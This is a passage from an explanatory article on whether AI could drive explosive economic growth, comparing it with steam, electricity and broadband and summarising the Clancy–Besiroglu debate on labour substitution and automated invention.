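A third option is to compare AI with past general-purpose technologies, such as steam. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026) describes these as technologies that spread to most sectors, keep improving and make further inventions easier. The post finds some indication in British industry data that AI is adding to productivity in a pattern similar to that of these earlier technologies.

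If AI belongs in this class, the record gives little reason to expect an explosion in growth. In the 2023 debate, Clancy listed electricity, the chemical revolution and computers, none of which disrupted steady US growth. The economist Tyler Cowen makes the same point in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), replying to a forecast that US growth would pass 20% within ten years. The second Industrial Revolution, which began around 1870, produced an entirely different world within fifty years, but he knows of no extreme growth figures from then. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits the spread of broadband with about one percentage point of US growth in the late 1990s.

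Besiroglu replies, consistent with his paper with Erdil, that none of these technologies could fully substitute for labour, so the economy's main fixed input remained fixed. The steady growth of the electric age would therefore be no guide to growth in an economy where AI could do all human work. However, Erdil and Besiroglu say that other accounts of growth, in which institutions matter more than the number of workers, should lower confidence that adding AI workers would produce explosive growth.

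Clancy (2026), in *What if we could automate invention?*, largely accepts the reply as a matter of theory and gives a simple example. If each big step in technology takes twice as much research as the last, and the number of human inventors doubles every century, progress continues at one step a century. If robots do the inventing instead, and each step makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many of them, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. After a step that takes a century, the next three take twenty years, four years and less than one year. As with other weak links, growth stays steady if people still have to do an important part of the inventing.

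The two sides disagree mainly about whether, and how soon, AI will become a different class of technology from electricity. In 2023, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance if AI came to automate the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. At the end of their debate, Besiroglu said that any probability from 25% to 75% was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

Measuring how much labour is still needed to supply AI would help narrow the gap. *Explosive growth from substitution* identifies labour's share of income in the AI supply chain as the most uncertain number in the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and reports that nobody has seriously tried to estimate it. If most of what buyers pay for AI ends up as wages for chip engineers, electricians and builders, the supply of AI still depends on the supply of people, as the supply of electricity did. If the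 share is small and falling, the economy is becoming able to make AI mostly from its own output.
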